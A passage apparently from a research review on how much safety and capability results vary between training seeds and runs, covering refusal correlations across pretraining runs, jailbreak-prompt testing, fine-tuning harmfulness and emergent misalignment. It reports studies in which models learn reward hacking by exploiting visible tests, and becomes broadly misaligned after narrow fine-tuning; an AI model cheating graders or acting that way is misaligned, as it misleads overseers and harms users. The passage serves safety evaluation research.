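The training data also contained statements to copy, some with a structure that favours the right rule. When these made up 10% of the copied statements, average accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%. Individual seeds scored either 0% or 80–100%. Even when all the copied statements favoured the right rule, some seeds learned the wrong one.

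Larger models varied more between seeds here. With three layers, most seeds scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. A forecaster extrapolating from the three-layer models might have predicted about 85%, but hardly any six-layer run scored that. The larger models applied one rule consistently, but which rule they applied differed between seeds. The training examples fit both rules, as they did for the models that McCoy and colleagues tested on sentence pairs.

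### Forecasting a two-group outcome

At the second size in the invented example, a run has a 30% chance of scoring 0.9 and a 70% chance of scoring 0.1. The average and standard deviation are

average = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

standard deviation = (0.9 − 0.1) × sqrt(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.37

The mean score is 0.34, but no run scores that. The usual 95% interval extends from −0.38 to 1.06, which includes every possible score and some impossible ones. An interval of one standard deviation on either side of the mean ends at 0.71, below the scores of the successful runs.

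These figures apply to a team that has seen both groups. If a team trains only three runs, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of them learns the skill (the match with the average is a coincidence). The standard deviation across the runs is then zero, and the team would conclude that the recipe reliably produces models without the skill. The next run would still have a 30% chance of learning it, which is a serious problem if the skill is dangerous.

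A team cannot estimate the spread between runs from the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise of a single run, because a run stuck at 0.1, like an outlier run, can have a steady score. If the team predicts that a second run will match the first, it will be right 58% of the time and wrong by 0.8 on the zero-to-one scale the other 42%.

A more useful forecast gives the probability that a seed learns the skill and the typical score with and without it, here a 30% chance of about 0.9 and a 70% chance of about 0.1. Estimating that probability takes many runs, as with the outlier rate in the PolyPythias. Even with 24 successes in 80 runs, the plausible range is about 20% to 40%.

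### Limits of the language-model result, and the question of time

The Qwen experiment is only a rough imitation of repeated pretraining. The restarts shared the same pretrained lower layers, which would tend to make them more alike than independent runs, but giving a trained model a random output layer and retraining it briefly creates a difficulty that normal pretraining does not. The original model could already answer multiple-choice questions, and the restarts tested whether it would recover the format. The 10% mixture may have split the runs only because it was close to the minimum needed to recover it. It is unknown how often a full pretraining run of a large model meets such a borderline case.

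Zhao and colleagues also measured finished models, so their results concern size and data, while a checkpoint forecaster needs to know how skills develop during training. Some evidence comes from very small models. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes models of 12,000 parameters that learned to add two numbers and keep the last digit. In one setting, all ten seeds eventually learned the rule, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed near chance until a sharp rise that came after about 320 passes over the data for the earliest seed and 760 for the latest. An evaluator who tested the models after 500 passes would probably have found that some had learned the rule and others had not yet.

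When runs split into two groups at a checkpoint, the runs without the skill may therefore just be late to learn it. The failed Qwen runs may have been late too, since the smaller model trained for only two passes over its data. Failure looks more lasting in *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), where one of ten seeds persistently failed to generalise on one task.

A same-run forecast depends heavily on when the jump happens. Suppose 30% of runs eventually learn a skill, and half of those learn it by the midpoint of training. A run that has not learned it by then still has a chance of 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, of learning it later. A forecaster cannot estimate that chance from the run's flat curve alone, because runs that will learn the skill look the same before the jump as runs that never will.

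### Safety behaviours

Safety behaviours such as refusal or deception could split in this way, but no study seems to have trained enough runs of one recipe, and tested the results for separate groups, to show it. The closest evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in training by cheating the grader instead of doing the task. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems with no penalty for cheating. Depending on the settings, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. These overall shares do not show whether the seeds fell into separate groups.

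There is better evidence that runs differ in when reward hacking starts. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems with exploitable tests, ten times for each of eight recipes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers exploited the tests. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in the other five, their forecast was off by 24% on average and by 45% for the worst recipe. A higher rate of cheating before this training did not reliably mean an earlier onset.

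A plausible reason for this is that a run has to produce a cheating answer by chance before training can reward it, and once rewarded, the behaviour spreads quickly. Consistent with this, Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem could make cheating start earlier. At a checkpoint between the earliest and latest onsets, some runs would then be cheating on most problems and others on few. However, Deng and colleagues did not test whether the runs fall into two groups, and the runs may differ more in when they start to cheat than in whether they do.

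Studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, are harder to interpret. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. They compared models that had trained on insecure code with models that had trained on secure code, scoring alignment from 0 to 10. Two models were significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. The three look like cases of seeds splitting, but the scores do not support that very well:

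| Model | Misalignment effect, first seed | Misalignment effect, second seed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (significant) | 1.21 (significant) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 (significant) | One seed only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 (significant) | One seed only |

The effect in Llama's "unaffected" seed was almost the same as in Qwen3-235B's "affected" one. A significance test sorts runs into two classes even when the effects vary continuously, and two runs per model are too few to show whether seeds fall into two distinct groups. Timing also varied by seed. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, although these figures depend on the same significance cut-off.

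Two other studies give some evidence against a split between seeds. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models with two seeds each, after teaching them about possible hacks through synthetic documents. Both seeds of each Olmo model learned to hack, and both seeds of each GPT-OSS model failed to. If each seed had a 50% chance of learning to hack, all four pairs would agree only one time in 16. But if each seed had a 90% chance of its model's more likely outcome, all four pairs would agree 45% of the time, so uneven splits remain possible. The degree of misalignment was less consistent between seeds. On the Frame Colleague test, the two seeds of the smaller Olmo model behaved badly 65% and 39% of the time.

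*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) searched for an alternative outcome by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning. It found no strong runs that fitted the training data at least as well and were also better aligned. This is evidence against a separate group of well-aligned runs in that case, though the search varied the schedule, not just the seed.

In the MMLU mixtures, runs disagreed when the data contained barely enough examples of a skill, but not when it contained plenty. This suggests that most runs should learn to refuse plainly harmful requests, because developers usually train refusal directly on many examples. Behaviour on unusual prompts that the training hardly covers, such as some jailbreaks, seems more likely to vary by seed. Researchers had little chance to check this before the recent work of Chang and colleagues, who note that earlier studies compared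 refusal within one run or between different models, never across runs of one data recipe.

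## Refusal behaviour after repeated pretraining on the same data

Chang and colleagues compared refusals across 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 datasets, to test whether models with the same pretraining data and safety training fail to refuse the same prompts.

### The 150 models and their scores

The researchers began with DataDecide, a public collection of models that includes three one-billion-parameter runs for each of 25 data recipes. The recipes differ in where the text comes from and in how the developers filtered and mixed it. Each run processed 100 billion tokens, and the three runs on a recipe differ only in their seed.

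Chang and colleagues post-trained the finished model from each pretraining run, called a base model, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 example conversations, some of which show how to refuse harmful requests. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which used about 378,000 pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better answer in each pair. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. Combining 25 data recipes, three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds gave 150 models.

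Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public safety tests 20 times each, for about 9.6 million answers in total. An automatic judge, WildGuard, labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its remaining answers that WildGuard did not label as refusals.

One answer per prompt would have been too few to measure refusal reliably. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the decision to refuse or comply changed at least once on 32% of 876 harmful prompts across 20 combinations of sampling seed and temperature.

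### Correcting a correlation for sampling noise

Chang and colleagues measured prompt-level agreement between two models by correlating their non-refusal rates across all the prompts. With 20 answers per prompt, a measured rate has a standard error of sqrt(0.25/20), or 11 percentage points, if the true rate is 50%. This noise would make even two identical models correlate at less than 1, so a raw correlation understates how alike any two models are.

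The correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, estimates how high the correlation would be without this noise:

1. Split each model's 20 answers per prompt into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, compute the non-refusal rates from each half, and correlate the two sets of rates. Call the result h.
2. Each half has only ten answers per prompt, so h understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this: reliability = 2h/(1 + h).
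3. Divide the raw correlation between the two models by sqrt(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

If each model's two halves correlate at 0.896, each model's reliability is 2 × 0.896 / (1 + 0.896), or 0.945. That is typical of twelve models that Chang and colleagues trained on one of the data recipes. The raw correlation among those models was 0.930 between models built on the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models built on different runs. Dividing by 0.945 gives corrected correlations of 0.984 and 0.812.

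As a check on the method, the same twelve models were post-trained a second time with the same post-training seeds, and only the division of work among the processors changed. The old and new versions had a raw correlation of 0.945 and a corrected correlation of 0.9999, as expected of models that behave almost identically.

The correction removes only the noise from sampling answers. If the judge misreads a certain style of refusal and both models write in that style, the error appears in every half and remains in the result. A correlation also doesn't measure differences in level, so a model that fails to refuse 10 percentage points more often on every prompt still correlates perfectly with the original.

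### Agreement on individual prompts

The average corrected correlations depended on what the two models had in common:

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and safety data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |
| Pretraining run, but not the safety data | 0.558 |
| Pretraining data, but neither the run nor the safety data | 0.470 |

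The first three figures are averages over all 25 data recipes, and the last two come from one data recipe. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by a further 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for every data recipe. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite in writing beforehand, expecting the data to matter at least as much as the seed, so they are unlikely to have shaped the analysis to fit their expectations.

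A forecaster can translate a correlation r into an error. If non-refusal rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of s, the best straight-line prediction of one model's rates from another's has a typical error of

s × sqrt(1 − r²)

Suppose s is 30 points. With no other model to go by, a forecaster who predicts the average rate for every prompt is typically wrong by 30 points. Using a model from the same pretraining run reduces the error to 5 points, a model from a different run on the same data to 18, and a model trained on different data to 19. For predicting individual refusals in a new run, a model from another run on the same data is therefore hardly better than one trained on different data.

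Even the 0.811 partly reflects agreement that any two models would show, because all of them tend to refuse the plainest requests and to fail on the same difficult prompts. For the 1,212 prompts that reuse the same requests and wordings, the researchers estimated how hard each request and each wording was for each model and subtracted both, leaving the part that depended on the particular combination of request and wording. For that part, the gap in agreement between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

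In the bottom rows of the table, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with other public ones. Two models from one pretraining run then agreed less (0.558) than models from different runs with the same safety examples (0.811). The finding that the run matters more than the data therefore applies only to pretraining data. A team that tests its checkpoints with a stand-in for the final safety training would probably forecast individual refusals badly, even within the same run.

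### Carrying a list of failures from one run to another

Red teams, who test models for weaknesses, usually produce a list of prompts that the model failed to refuse. Chang and colleagues counted a prompt as a reliable failure if the model failed to refuse it at least 90% of the time. A reliable failure in one model was also a reliable failure in another model from the same pretraining run 75% of the time, compared with 61% for a model from a different run on the same data and 59% for a model pretrained on different data. Sampling noise affects all three figures and is one reason the first is not closer to 100%.

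The list of prompts that a model refuses least often carries over to other models much better as a whole than prompt by prompt. The researchers used half of each model's answers to pick the tenth of the prompts it refused least often, then measured how often it failed to refuse them in the other half, so that prompts included by luck would not inflate the result. On the same prompts, the rate of failing to refuse was 99.4% of the first model's rate for a model from the same pretraining run, 93.1% for a model from another run on the same data, and 91.9% for a model trained on different data. A safety team can thus expect a new run to do nearly as badly on the old list overall, but it cannot tell whether a particular failure persists without testing it.

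The differences between runs also persist across post-training seeds. Chang and colleagues matched profiles of non-refusal rates between models with different post-training seeds, and identified which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from every time. With a random 50 prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time. They identified the data recipe of a run they had not seen before in only 24 of 50 attempts, although guessing would have succeeded in about two.

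### The average refusal rate

The data had more influence on how often a model refused than on which prompts it refused. To measure this, Chang and colleagues split the variance of the models' average non-refusal rates into three parts:

variance of the average rate = variance between data recipes + variance between runs + variance between post-training seeds

The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). These intervals are wide, and with only 25 data recipes and three runs of each, the ranking of the three could easily be different. The researchers could not show that the pretraining run matters more than the post-training seed for the average rate, because the interval for the difference between the two variances included zero.

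This is consistent with the results for individual prompts. If one data recipe makes models fail to refuse somewhat more often on nearly every prompt, the average failure rate rises but the correlation hardly changes.

The 49% also depends on the judge and the type of prompt. Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second judge, Qwen3Guard, and on harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake. The table gives the standard deviation from each source in percentage points, with its share of the variance in brackets. The shares in the last two rows are approximate, because they come from squaring the rounded standard deviations:

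| Prompts and judge | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, WildGuard | 3.5 (51%) | 2.7 (31%) | 2.1 (18%) |
| Jailbreak prompts, Qwen3Guard | 1.7 (24%) | 2.4 (48%) | 1.8 (27%) |
| Harmless prompts, WildGuard | 1.6 (11%) | 4.1 (73%) | 1.9 (16%) |

The first row differs slightly from the 49%, 32% and 19% because those figures include an adjustment for the judge's errors. With the second judge, the data accounts for only about a quarter of the variance, and the run becomes the largest source. There is no strong reason to prefer the first judge, since when people checked a sample of labels, Qwen3Guard was right 89.6% of the time and WildGuard 88.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. The effect of the run changes less between judges, with a standard deviation of 2.4 to 2.7 points on jailbreak prompts under both.

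These differences between runs seem to be real differences in tendency. Van der Wal and colleagues suspected that unreliable tests caused the variation in their bias scores, and two runs could likewise have different average refusal rates just because they fail on different prompts. With a correlation of 0.811, however, this would produce a typical gap of at most half a point between two runs across 3,212 independent prompts, while the measured spread implies 3.8 points (2.7 × √2). Even if the prompts were so closely related that they were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the limit would be about 3.1 points. Part of the gap could still come from the judge, if it is more lenient towards the style of some models.

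A forecaster can use these figures to calculate the error for a new pretraining run, as for the accuracy benchmarks. The standard deviation of one model around the average for its data recipe is 3.44 points, so the 95% error when using one model to predict another from a new run is 1.96 × √2 × 3.44, or ±9.5 points. If only the post-training seed changes, the error is ±5.8 points. The binomial formula would give ±1.7 points because it accounts only for the choice of prompts.

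These errors are large compared with the differences a team might hope to detect. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the ranking based on all six models per recipe in 23% of cases. More post-training runs help little. Using four post-training seeds on one base model reduces the standard error from 3.44 to 2.93 points, while using three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduces it to 1.99. However, pretraining a model took about 745 GPU-hours, compared with about 30 for post-training.

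### Repeating a run from the same seed

All the pretraining runs compared so far had different seeds. The two reruns from an original seed show how much the seed itself contributes. They started from the same parameters and processed the data in the same order as the original run, but on different hardware and with somewhat different software.

If the seed determined how a model refuses, models from the reruns should have agreed with the original at a correlation of about 0.985, as two models built on one base model do for this data recipe. The three runs from the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs from different seeds, so sharing a seed closed about 18% of the gap between 0.814 and 0.985. Even this small gain is uncertain because it rests on three pairs of runs, with correlations of 0.839, 0.842 and 0.851, and the most similar pair with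 different seeds reached 0.833. On harmless prompts, runs from the same seed agreed less than runs from different seeds, at 0.819 against 0.851.

The reruns' prediction error on unseen text and average benchmark scores were well within the normal range for the data recipe, so a developer looking at those figures would have had no reason to expect different refusals.

One further run shared only its initial parameters with the original, and another shared only its data order. Sharing either one did not make refusals more alike. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

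#### How the hardware separates two identical runs

Chang and colleagues tested how quickly rounding differences in the hardware separate training runs by starting three runs from the same parameters, with the same seed, code and settings. Two ran on one machine and the third on another machine of the same type. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of parameters differed. The total difference was only 2.5 millionths of the parameters' size at that point, but it grew to about 2% by step 100. The runs on the same machine separated about as quickly as the runs on different machines.

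The differences kept growing in the full-length rerun. Two unrelated sets of parameters with the same overall size lie about 1.41 (√2) times that size apart. On this scale, runs from different seeds ended 1.42 apart, and the first rerun ended 1.34 from the original. It had covered most of that distance by step 2,500 of 69,369. The reruns were therefore almost as different from the original as a run with a new seed would have been. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that tiny changes early in training can lead a network to a different solution.

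Changing the hardware and software had little additional effect. Agreement between the two reruns, which used the same hardware and software, was only 0.011 higher than agreement between the first rerun and the original, and the 95% interval for this difference included zero.

Post-training was much less sensitive. When the researchers post-trained twelve models a second time, the new versions were not identical to the first ones either, but their refusals matched almost perfectly. A likely reason is that post-training starts from a fully trained model and changes its parameters only slightly, whereas small differences in pretraining have a long time to grow.

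#### What fixing the seed does not control

Using the first run's checkpoints to forecast a rerun means forecasting a new run, even if the seed is the same, and adds nearly all the extra uncertainty of a new run.

Matching seeds also does not make a fair comparison between two sets of training data, because sharing a seed barely keeps two models alike. Suppose a team trains one model on ordinary text and another on text with extra safety material, using the same seed for both. The models' refusals would probably have differed almost as much without the safety material, so the team could be wrong to attribute the difference to it. The paired comparisons in the MultiBERTs study worked because each treated model continued from the parameters of an untreated one, which kept the two alike.

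Some software has settings that force a processor to add numbers in a fixed order. Chang and colleagues left these off, so they cannot say whether a fully deterministic run would repeat exactly. Even an exact repeat would not show how far other runs might differ from it.

### Model size and errors by the judge

The largest models in the study have one billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots have, and all the models come from one collection of runs and one style of post-training. The gap between models from the same run and models from different runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The researchers had predicted that it would shrink steadily with size, but it rose slightly before falling. Three sizes of small model are too few to estimate the gap for a model hundreds of times larger.

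Errors by the judge, WildGuard, matter more for the average rates than for the correlations. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers without seeing the judge's labels. WildGuard identified nearly all the answers they considered non-refusals, but they agreed with only 53% of its non-refusal labels, so its non-refusal rate was roughly double theirs. If it overestimates the rate by the same factor for every model, the ±9.5 points above correspond to about ±5 points in the true rate. The audit had only about 16 answers per data recipe, too few to show whether the factor was the same for all recipes.

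Two models from one pretraining run write very similar answers, so a repeated error by the judge could make their refusals look more alike than they are. To test this, the same two people labelled 1,200 answers from four models. Agreement was higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's. The judge is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, but the gap's size is uncertain, since the interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294. The two people also disagreed fairly often about what counted as a refusal (a kappa of 0.65).

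The study is a preprint, and no other group has repeated it. It covers only the end of pretraining, so it does not show how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the final model's refusals.

### Branches of one run that differ only at the end

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied the last part of pretraining. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from its checkpoint at 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens (about 1% more) of a different kind of text: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, discussions of how AI systems should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

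The researchers measured refusals on three sets of harmful requests after each stage. They also post-trained the original checkpoint without any extra text. The table shows average refusal rates over the three sets, with three post-training seeds per model:

| Text in the last 1% of pretraining | Refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning | Points lost during DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
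| No extra text | 87.6% | 37.8 | 49.8% |
| Ordinary web text | 89.5% | 32.2 | 57.3% |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 | 64.2% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model with safety text refused slightly less than the one with web text, so these rates gave no sign of the later difference. DPO then reduced refusals in both models, because its examples rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety, but the drop was much smaller in the model with safety text. The same happened when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task. Both models learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the model with web text and by 6.1 points in the model with safety text.

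The order of the text also mattered. A copy trained on filtered web text and then safety text lost an average of 21 points during DPO, while a copy trained on the same texts in the opposite order lost 36. Of the remaining kinds of text, only the synthetic educational material gave clear protection, and the protection varied between tests.

Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training with three seeds, but they seem to have trained each copy on its extra text only once, so some of the difference between two copies could be chance variation in that stretch of pretraining. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because in a repeat with a Pythia model, the model trained on extra web text lost 25.3 points and the one trained on extra safety text lost 10.5. The size of the effect is still less certain than the small variation between post-training seeds suggests.

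On OLMo 2, the model with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and an automatic classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were, so the higher refusal rate was not purely a gain in safety.

### What this means for a same-run forecast

A forecaster who followed the OLMo 2 run and fully post-trained the checkpoint at 49 billion tokens would have predicted a refusal rate of about 50%. After 1% more pretraining, the rate was 57% or 64%, depending on the text used. The forecast would have been off by 7 or 14 points, even though it used a checkpoint from near the end of the same run. Part of the error comes from the choice of text, which the developer knows in advance. A forecast of refusals should therefore state what data the rest of the run will use, and a team that changes its data mixture late in training should measure the refusal rate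 again.

The effect shrinks when the final text makes up a smaller share of training. When the same 500 million tokens were added after 504 billion, the advantage of safety text fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, too small to distinguish from chance. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. A few hundred million tokens of different text should therefore matter little near the end of a very long run. A late stage that made up 1% of such a run would be far larger, and nobody has tested one at that scale.

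The copies showed similar refusal behaviour after supervised fine-tuning and diverged only during DPO, so a team that stops its test after the first stage, perhaps to save computation, can miss a large difference. To forecast the released model's refusals, the team needs to put each checkpoint through every stage of the planned post-training.

Forecasting refusals from measurements of the base model, without post-training it, would take less compute. Chang and colleagues predicted that such measurements would reveal the part of a model's later refusal behaviour that was particular to its run. Their result was 0.014, with an interval that included zero, and it fell below the thresholds they had set in advance. They may have chosen the wrong measurements, but their result does not support forecasting a run's individual refusals without post-training it first.

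A checkpoint from halfway through pretraining probably predicts the final model's refusals less well than the finished base model does, but better than a different run would. If so, its agreement with the final model on individual prompts would be between 0.811 and 0.984. In the PolyPythias, a checkpoint's multiple-choice answers began to predict its own final model's answers better than another seed's final answers did only after about 7% of training. Repeating that comparison for refusals would require post-training a series of checkpoints from several runs, at roughly 30 GPU-hours each for models of this size.

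## Safety scores after repeated fine-tuning and repeated sampling

Few teams can afford to repeat a pretraining run, but fine-tuning costs far less, and several groups have repeated it to see how much a safety score varies by chance. Their runs all start from the same pretrained model, so the spread in scores excludes variation from pretraining and applies most directly to forecasts made during post-training.

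### Five seeds of the same fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how training on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two general datasets of instructions and answers, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times, with different seeds, for five epochs (passes over the data), and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. They then tested every checkpoint on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the checkpoint fulfilled, as judged by a grading model.

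In all four combinations, the score rose well above the original model's, and with more epochs it kept rising or stayed high. The exact score was much less repeatable than this pattern. After four epochs on Dolly, a Llama model sampled at a temperature of 0.7 could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

Measurement noise alone would probably not produce a gap that large. For a score near 0.78 on 440 prompts, the binomial standard error is 2.0 points. The highest and lowest of five independent scores differ by about 2.3 standard errors on average, or 4.6 points. The average gap from noise should be smaller here because all five models answered the same prompts. The reliability figures of Chang and colleagues imply that a little over half of the variance on their jailbreak prompts came from sampling the answers. If the same share applied here, the average gap would be about 3.4 points.

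The 9-point gap is also the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues found, and they had 20 groups of five checkpoints at a temperature of 0.7. If the full binomial error applied, a 9-point gap would appear by chance in at least one of the 20 groups about one time in five. With the smaller estimate, it would happen less than 1% of the time. The seeds therefore probably produced models with different tendencies to comply, though typically by less than 9 points.

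A range of 9 points among five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. A forecast of a new run from one earlier run would have a 95% error of about ±11 points, compared with ±5.8 points for a change of post-training seed, calculated from Chang and colleagues' figures. A forecaster could have predicted from one seed that harmfulness would rise and still been far off about its final level.

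Smaller effects are harder to detect from one run. On both datasets, the Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single run might have reached a different conclusion, as Fraser and colleagues point out.

### When the direction changes too

Harmfulness increased much less when Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with ones written by the original Llama model. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer than the original after one epoch and slightly less safe by the end. A forecast from the first checkpoint would have had the wrong sign, even averaged over five seeds, because the average itself changed direction.

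They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca with five seeds, using the company's fine-tuning service. Average harmfulness fell below that of the original model, but the scores still varied widely between seeds. A safety evaluation was listed in the service's log, so OpenAI may have added safeguards that outside researchers could not observe.

In a later study at the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of one to eight billion parameters on science questions, mathematics problems and other tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness followed a different trajectory than in the earlier study, generally rising in the first two epochs and then falling. Both eight-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had started, and only the smallest model became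 more harmful on average.

The two studies used different tasks, training settings and graders, so it is unclear what caused the difference. Vishnubhotla and colleagues varied the fine-tuning settings instead of the seed, so the spread they report does not measure random-seed variance. A change in safety score that has the same direction across five seeds of one recipe is good evidence about that recipe but weak evidence about others.

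### Changing answers from an unchanged model

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters without training them further. He gave each model 876 harmful requests and sampled 20 answers to each, using four temperatures and five sampling seeds. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. (The 32% mentioned earlier is for one of these models with a different judge.) Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance, so a two-way score varies less. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way system, compared with 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

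A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. The unstable requests were mostly ones where it is unclear what counts as harmful. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Higher temperatures made answers less stable. With five answers per request at a single temperature, 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature zero and 13% to 24% at a temperature of one.

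Even so, the average can barely move when many individual answers change. Suppose a model always refuses 657 of the 876 requests and has a 20% chance of complying with each of the other 219. Nearly all of those 219 would change label at least once in 20 tries, which gives a flip rate of about 25%, close to the one Larsen found. The expected compliance rate is 5%. The standard deviation of the rate in one round of testing is

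sqrt(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n = sqrt(219 × 0.2 × 0.8)/876 = 0.7 points

where pᵢ is the chance of complying with request i and n is the number of requests. Between two rounds, about 70 requests would get a different label, roughly half in each direction, and the compliance rate would typically change by only about 1 point.

This cancellation depends on the changes being independent. If a new fine-tuning seed raised the chance of complying from 20% to 40% on all 219 borderline requests, the rate would rise from 5% to 10%. Using ten times as many prompts would cut the random movement to about 0.3 points but leave the 5-point rise unchanged. The 9-point gap in the Llama runs means that 40 more of the 440 requests changed in one direction than in the other.

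A steady average is also a poor measure of the risk from someone who repeats a request. A model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 20 independent tries. A forecast of that risk should predict compliance over repeated attempts rather than the refusal rate on one attempt.

The number of answers a team needs depends on the temperature. For one of the models, Larsen compared a single answer's label with the most common label among five. The two labels matched on 98.7% of requests at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. The five include the single answer, so agreement with a much larger sample would probably be a little lower.

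### When a seed moves many answers together

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for any one token, to reason in Greek. They trained the same configuration on 59,107 examples three times, changing only the seed. The test had 1,000 questions on mathematics, common sense and logic, and the models answered at temperature zero:

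| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The earlier estimate that training variation is roughly twice the sampling error comes from these runs. Their scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the two kinds of error could be nearly equal or far apart. The scores look more like two similar runs and one failure than an even scatter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also suggest an occasional failure mode, which would make the standard deviation a poor summary, as it is for skills that some seeds do not learn.

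The logic results show that changing the seed can shift many answers in the same direction. The test asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. In one configuration, a change of seed reduced the share of true conclusions that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Its results on false and unknown conclusions hardly changed.

The largest difference between recipes in the study had been 6.3 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with a standard deviation of 4.4, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect that difference reliably, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2 points. Because of the extra run, they withdrew five conclusions they had already written.

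Some of the study's behavioural measures varied much more between models than others. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as the training data had taught them, and the typical length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. But the rate at which they failed to give the answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Behaviour that almost all the training examples demonstrate probably varies little between seeds. Because a measure at its maximum cannot vary much, the agreement on Greek is weaker evidence of stability than the similar lengths.

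### Emergent misalignment, seed by seed

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broader bad behaviour, in 2025 after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. In the usual test, the model answers a few open questions, such as what it would wish for, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

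Schreiber and Goldstein publish results for each seed, which few studies do. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model they tested, the misalignment effect was 3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with the other. Five models had a significant effect with at least one seed. In each of them, the effect had the same sign with both seeds, and the two sizes differed by 0.2 to 1.4 points. This resembles the harmfulness scores of the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models, where the direction repeated more reliably than the level. But selecting models with a significant effect makes agreement in sign more likely.

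The same seed produced the larger effect in all five models, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The seed may have given every model the same order of training examples, but there is too little evidence to tell.

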